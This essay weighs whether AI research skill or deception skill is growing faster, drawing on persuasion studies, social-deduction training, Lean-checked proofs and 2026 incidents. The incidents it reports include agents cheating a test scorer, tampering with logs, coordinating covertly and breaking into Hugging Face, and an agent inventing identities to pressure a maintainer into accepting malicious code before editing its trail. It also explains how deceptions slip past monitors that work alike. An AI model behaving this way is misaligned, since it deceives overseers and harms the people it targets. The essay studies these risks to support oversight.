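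The advantage came largely from the number of claims the AI made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that it had lied or made things up.

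*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested falsehood more directly. Nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative. Instructing the models to say only accurate things made them far less effective at promoting the theories. So the models persuaded people partly by deceiving them, and were already good enough at it to fool ordinary people. Later corrections reversed the effect, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories.

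An overseer is in a better position than these participants, who had little reason to check what they read. An overseer can take a transcript away and look up its claims, which removes the model's advantage of speed. But that advantage returns if AI systems produce more research than people have time to check, and automating research is meant to produce that much. Questioning a model may also help less than it seems, because it gives a lying model more chances to explain away its slips as well as more chances to make them. According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), models were 41–52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message.

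The evidence is much weaker for hidden persuasion, the kind that most resembles deceiving an overseer. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, so it may have lacked opportunities more than skill. An agent that has to stay inconspicuous while doing its assigned work would face the same limit, unless that work is about the subject.

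The effect of talking to an AI that Hackenburg and colleagues measured also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the ability measured in these studies has not turned into visible influence in the real world, and warns that the same may be true of other skills that are hard to grade. Likewise, results from games and surveys may not show that models could fool an alert overseer. Fading is less reassuring in that case, though, because a model may only need to be convincing until someone approves an experiment or a release.

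### Games that score every lie

All of this skill developed without regular reward for deceiving, but some researchers have supplied that reward on purpose. In 2024, a team at OpenAI trained models on school mathematics in "prover-verifier games". A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that a small checking model accepted, and a "sneaky" prover earned it for wrong solutions that the checker accepted. The checker got harder to fool as training went on, but the sneaky prover's skill carried over to people, who became worse at spotting the errors in its solutions when working under time pressure.

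Sarkar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model on another version of Among Us. Winning and losing taught it little about discussion, because a crewmate can accuse the right player and still lose. The researchers therefore asked every crewmate, after each message, whom it would vote for, and rewarded the crewmate who had just spoken with

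(total belief in the true impostor after the message) − (total belief before it)

If three listeners assigned probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 to the true impostor, and the message raised them to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, the speaker earned 0.5, the sum of the three increases. The impostor received −0.5, so it earned partial credit for any suspicion it deflected.

With this training, crewmates won twice as often as they did with standard reinforcement learning. Impostors trained against them learned to imitate their way of talking and to accuse others in return, but the crewmates still won 51–56% of games. The crewmates also learned some dishonesty, inventing evidence to get the real impostor voted out. Their reward depended on what the others believed, and a made-up sighting could be as convincing as a real one.

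Later work confirms that the final result of a game is an unreliable training signal. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on six games, rewarding them only for winning. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training, then fell to 0.38. Rewards for particular skills worked better. One model's accuracy at identifying players' sides in the game Avalon rose from 55% to 78%. Models also learned to steer other players' votes, but only when the reward measured that effect closely.

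He, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success using wins and losses as feedback in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on three games, always against Gemma-3-27B. The table shows how often the trained model won across six games, against Gemma and against a newer model it had not played against in training.

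| Side and opponent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceivers, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Deceivers, against the unseen model | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Truth-seekers, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Truth-seekers, against the unseen model | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much better at deceiving the opponent it trained against but no better at deceiving a new one. Its gains in detecting deceivers carried over almost completely. Imitation training improved deception against both opponents. In this experiment, the deception skill that transferred came from examples of how good players talk, and pretraining would supply it the same way. He and colleagues tested only one unseen model, and they suggest that training against a variety of opponents might teach more general deception.

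The kind of deception also changed. The share of the hidden players' speeches that framed someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% after imitation to 34% after reinforcement learning, while the share containing statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. The model had shifted towards accusations that nobody could disprove from the record of the game. A similar shift appeared in a separate test, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news from a user. After somewhat longer training, outright lies fell from 47% to 31% of conversations, and concealment or evasion rose from 27% to 45%. A check for false statements alone would have shown an improvement, even though truthful answers were no more common than before.

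### Overseers who change their checks

Research training strengthens general skills that can help a model deceive, but how much they help depends on what else the deception requires. As a made-up example, suppose a deception succeeds only if the model carries out its plan flawlessly and the plan is one that would get past its overseer's checks. Training raises the chance of flawless execution from 20% to 90%, but only one plan in ten would get past the checks. The success rate then rises from 2% to 9%, and better execution alone cannot raise it above 10%.

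To deceive better, a model has to learn what its particular overseer looks for. It gets few rewarded lies to learn from, but it can also work this out by reasoning, which requires none. Models' guesses about their graders are often wrong, but these guesses should improve as models get better at reasoning in general, and the scarcity of rewarded lies doesn't prevent that.

Overseers can keep changing whom or what a model has to deceive. In He and colleagues' games, changing the opponent erased all the gains in the deceivers' success from reinforcement learning. But changing the overseer isn't always so effective, as the sneaky provers' success with human readers suggests.

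Developers also have tools that players in these games lack. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso fitted probes to the internal activity of Phi-4, a small open model, using examples in which it pretended to be honest or dishonest. In Among Us, the best probe ranked a deceptive output above an honest one more than 95% of the time. However, Phi-4 had never trained to get past a probe, and Wen and colleagues' probe failed on models that had learned to mislead people. The result may therefore not hold for a model that learned to deceive during training.

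General ability seems to have helped deceivers more than detectors so far, since reasoning models were strong impostors but only ordinary crewmates. But detection responds well to direct training, and a developer can provide as much of it as it likes. In a game, the developer knows who is lying and can reward every correct suspicion. Monitors trained this way could improve quickly while the deceivers get no matching practice. The monitors would still have to apply what they learned to flawed safety experiments, where the developer may not know the right answer.

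## Which skill has grown first so far

In 2026, AI models settled several of the most famous questions in mathematics. That year, AI agents also broke into other organisations' computers during tests, and one agent invented people to pressure a stranger into accepting malicious code. Most of the deception experiments above used far weaker models, so these events are some of the best evidence on whether skill at research or at deception developed first. They are hard to compare because overseers hear about a deception when it fails, so successful deceptions go uncounted, unlike successful proofs.

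### Four results in mathematics

Each of these results ended in a proof that Lean, the proof checker, accepted.

| Result | What was new | Lines of Lean | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | A computer-checked version of a known proof | 13 million | Occasional instructions about what to prove next |
| Classification of finite simple groups | A computer-checked version of a known proof, with repairs | 43.1 million | Engineers and mathematicians directing the agents |
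| Riemann hypothesis | The theorem itself | 17 million | Months of expert guidance |
| Invariant subspace problem | The theorem itself | 3,753 | Reading and confirming the proof, and improving its presentation |

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, but it left out many steps that Lean requires. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of agents running its model Claude filled in these steps over 11 days, proving 29,500 smaller theorems along the way. According to a timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the run began on 7 August, and the finished proof has no placeholders for unproved steps.

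The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which others, so each agent could see what to prove next. The run used about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem, and Lean could check each theorem separately. Christiano expected small tasks to be combined in much this way.

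Lean itself can accept an invalid proof. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bug that let a very short, bogus proof of that theorem pass. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and was fixed in a later version. A model in training could learn to exploit such a bug for reward, just as models learn to exploit gaps in test suites. Running several independent checkers can protect people who want to rely on a proof.

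In October the company Axiom finished an even larger job of the same kind. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, in more than 500 articles totalling some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents translated it in 24 days. Besides many small errors, the project exposed 34 noteworthy problems that the team had to resolve. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say they took another route because of an issue in the published argument.

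The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture since 1859 about how much the number of primes can differ from a smooth estimate, had no accepted proof to translate. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

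Volunteers verified the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code, and all of them got the same exported proof.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
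- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. Claude built one of the two, according to *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026) on the Chinese site 虎嗅网. If it had been the only checker, people would have been trusting a model to check its own work, but the independent checkers agreed with it.

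People played the smallest part in solving the invariant subspace problem. Anthropic announced the solution on 2 December. The problem concerns Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still has ordinary lengths and angles. Mathematicians had asked whether every well-behaved linear transformation of such a space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the zero point, into itself. An internal Claude model constructed a transformation that doesn't.

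Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an outside group rebuilding the proof and running it through three checkers. The group also tested whether the proof would still go through without a condition that the theorem needs, and Lean rejected that version. Two papers from 2023 had argued for the opposite answer. The audited proof is short enough for people to follow, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published a step-by-step explanation.

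### How much of this work had a checker

Lean checked all four finished proofs. Anthropic reports that Claude also often writes partial Lean proofs while looking for a new result, apparently to test its ideas before building on them. Few researchers in other fields can find out within minutes whether a step is sound.

Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the announced result. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve certain hard problems. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the one it announced. Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with the printed one, with no mechanical check. The Riemann proof avoided this difficulty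 because experts had written and vetted the formal statement beforehand.

A checked theorem can also come with an unchecked explanation. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes an earlier result from an OpenAI model on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Torres cites a later paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof of this result does not correspond to the written one. Readers therefore can't use the Lean check to judge whether the written argument works. The same gap could matter more in safety research, where people often need to understand why a method works to judge whether it will keep working on a stronger model.

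People do sometimes come to understand an AI's proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts unpacked an AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. AI models can also help people read proofs. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a colleague's 940-page draft proof of a more general hypothesis, written without AI. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. The draft was in ordinary prose, so the models were useful without Lean, but people can verify this kind of criticism once a model points it out.

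Mathematicians had also agreed on precise statements of all these problems long before. Nobody has written a formal statement of "this model is safe to deploy". Many of the Epoch AI staff tasks that models fell short on also lack a precise definition of success.

Models may have learned this skill from abundant, accurate reward, but mathematics also has an enormous written literature and needs no laboratory. Anthropic describes the model behind the Fermat proof as a general-purpose research model, so better pretraining and general reasoning may account for much of its success.

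### Three sets of incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of investigation for METR at OpenAI's premises. According to Greenblatt (2026), within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes helped each other through a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. At least one agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

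Most of this trickery targeted a program, which makes it reward hacking. The log tampering comes closer to deceiving overseers, since people use logs to find out what happened. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. If overseers had relied on those transcripts, they would have formed false beliefs about the agents' work.

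The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems for about four and a half days. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs, so the agents had failed to hide what they did there. Using a channel that overseers don't know about takes much less skill than giving them a false account that survives questioning, and the incident is mainly evidence that the agents could do the first.

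Anthropic reviewed four other incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) and found no attempt at concealment. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The incidents show recklessness and skill at hacking, but because there was no cover story to examine, they provide little evidence of how well the models could have lied.

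An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 came much closer to deliberately deceiving a person in one of AISI's tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, by Stokel-Walker, reports that the agent researched the maintainers of a real open-source software project, created fake online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

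The maintainer may have believed for a while that the identities were real, but still rejected the code. AISI discovered the activity partly by luck, because it had no system designed to watch the test as it ran, and its general monitoring happened to pick up unusual network traffic. The discovery also depended on evidence the agent didn't control, since the agent could edit its posts but not the record of its traffic.

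Such behaviour was uncommon even in this test. In 122 runs across seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, all in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two. Some agents in these runs also planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and some left accounts for later agents to reuse. Overseers who examine one run at a time could easily miss a plan that continues in the next run.

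### No common scale

Mathematicians can roughly rank theorems by how long people had failed to prove them, but deceptions have no similar ranking because their success depends on who is checking. A model that looks skilled when a busy volunteer checks its lies may look clumsy when an investigator with access to the server logs does.

Comparing models with people is more promising. Claude has now solved research problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades or longer, with much human guidance in one case and little in the other. The AISI case of deception has a human precedent. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, while apparently fake accounts pressed its maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained that control and added a backdoor, which an engineer discovered in March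 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

By that standard, the Mythos 5 agent knew the method but carried it out much less well. It didn't build trust over months, and its target turned it down. No known AI deception of an overseer has lasted close to two years. By this comparison, models are better than the best people at parts of mathematics but worse than the best people at long deceptions, which favours the hopeful argument. But the comparison includes only deceptions that were discovered, eventually for the human ones and quickly for the AI ones, and the best of either kind may never have been discovered.

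Developers and researchers are also known to have put more effort into helping models with mathematics than with deception. For the Fermat proof, Anthropic supplied dozens of agents, a purpose-built platform and six billion tokens. Alpöge spent months steering Claude towards the Riemann proof. No developer is known to have put comparable effort into helping a model deceive an alert investigator. Any comparison is therefore between the best that models can do in mathematics and whatever deception they happened to produce. Expert help might improve deception as much as it improved mathematics.

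### What stays out of sight

The number of known deceptions is a poor measure of skill at deception, even for a single model and a single set of overseers. As a made-up example, suppose models attempt 100 deceptions in one year and overseers catch 90% of them. The next year, better models attempt 300 and overseers catch 30%. The overseers see 90 incidents in both years, while undetected deceptions rise from 10 to 210. The record in mathematics is biased the other way, because companies announce the theorems their models prove and rarely list the ones the models tried and failed to prove. The public record therefore makes models look better at research than they are and worse at deception.

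Statisticians can partly correct for undetected deceptions with a method biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose one monitor reads transcripts and finds 40 deceptions, another watches network traffic and finds 30, and 20 of these are the same. The network monitor found half of the transcript monitor's 40 cases, so it probably finds about half of all deceptions. That would make the total about 60. The two monitors together found 50, so about 10 remain undetected.

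The estimate assumes that a deception that escapes one monitor is no more likely to escape the other, but skilled deceptions are more likely to escape both. If there were also 100 deceptions good enough to fool both monitors, the counts of 40, 30 and 20 would stay the same and the estimate would still be 60, but the true total would be 160. Wong and colleagues' model learned to get past one AI judge and then fooled three others, which suggests that such an undercount is a real danger when the monitors are alike.

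AISI reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor. If this is true, the fact that no one has found a long-running deception will be less reassuring each year.

What the public learns also depends on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI let outside investigators onto its premises after the Hugging Face attack, but Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company still hadn't disclosed everything. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one we get.

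### Tests that invite the behaviour

Most of these incidents happened in tests of hacking, which routinely involves deception. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and disabled the developers' safety filters, and some of its prompts contained mistakes. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks talk of an AI going rogue hides the human decisions that made the incident possible, and she worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm.

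Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, takes the incidents more seriously because agents from several developers repeatedly chose unauthorised routes when these looked useful. He points out that companies haven't managed to prevent this despite enormous financial reasons to do so. In some of AISI's runs, the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, so the task itself is unlikely to explain their behaviour.

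Mitchell and Hobbhahn mostly disagree about why the agents misbehaved. A permissive test is an advantage for measuring skill, because a model that holds back reveals little about what it can do. These tests, however, set the agents against software and outsiders. An agent that researches a maintainer and invents supporters for its code has shown that it can plan a deception, but no hacking test measures whether it could plan one against its own developers.

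### Three readings of the same year

The simplest reading is that models became skilled at research before they became skilled at deception. They have proved a theorem that people had tried to prove for 167 years, while their known deceptions ended with a rejected piece of code and a trail of server logs. The record supports this reading well for mathematics, where models learn with a nearly perfect checker. Extending it to safety research, which lacks such a checker, requires a reason to think that success in mathematics will carry over. It also requires a reason to expect that the best deceptions are among those that were discovered.

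Alternatively, the two skills may have grown together. The dates fit, since the attack on Hugging Face came in July and the Fermat proof in August. The methods were also similar. Claude's agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem by sharing a map of the remaining work, and OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries about the scorer on a message board. Greenblatt's summary describes the agents' efforts to trick the scorer as research and development. Coordinating hundreds of agents over several days is useful for both research and deception, so progress in one would bring progress in the other.

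But deception has nothing to match the Riemann proof. If general ability had raised both skills equally, we might expect at least one deception to have fooled experts for a long time. The run of incidents in mid-2026 could also have causes other than growing skill. Companies were running more powerful agents in hacking tests that had real internet access, sometimes by mistake, and the first disclosures may have prompted other companies to search their own records.

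Successful deceptions are missing from the record, so the most cautious reading is that we cannot tell which skill came first. The deceptions that failed still provide some evidence. If models had become highly skilled deceivers and often used the skill, some of their schemes should have failed after months of success, and we would have heard about them. So far we have heard only of schemes that lasted days, which is evidence against widespread, skilled deception. That evidence is weaker for recent models. The XZ backdoor was discovered more than two years after Jia Tan began, and a model released in the summer of 2026 has not existed long enough to be caught in anything similar. A model might also have the skill but seldom use it, and then late failures would be rare even if it were very capable.

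A better comparison would need deceptions that someone knows about in advance. Organisers could give a model the kind of help that Alpöge gave Claude and ask it to corrupt some of a set of safety experiments. Investigators who didn't know which experiments were corrupted would then have weeks to find them, with full access to code, logs and written reasoning. Because the organisers would know which ones were corrupted, they could count the deceptions that investigators missed as well as those they caught. The same models could also run honest versions of the experiments for experts to grade, which would test both skills on the same material. Because the organisers would have asked for the deception, the results would show how well a model can deceive but not how often it would do so.
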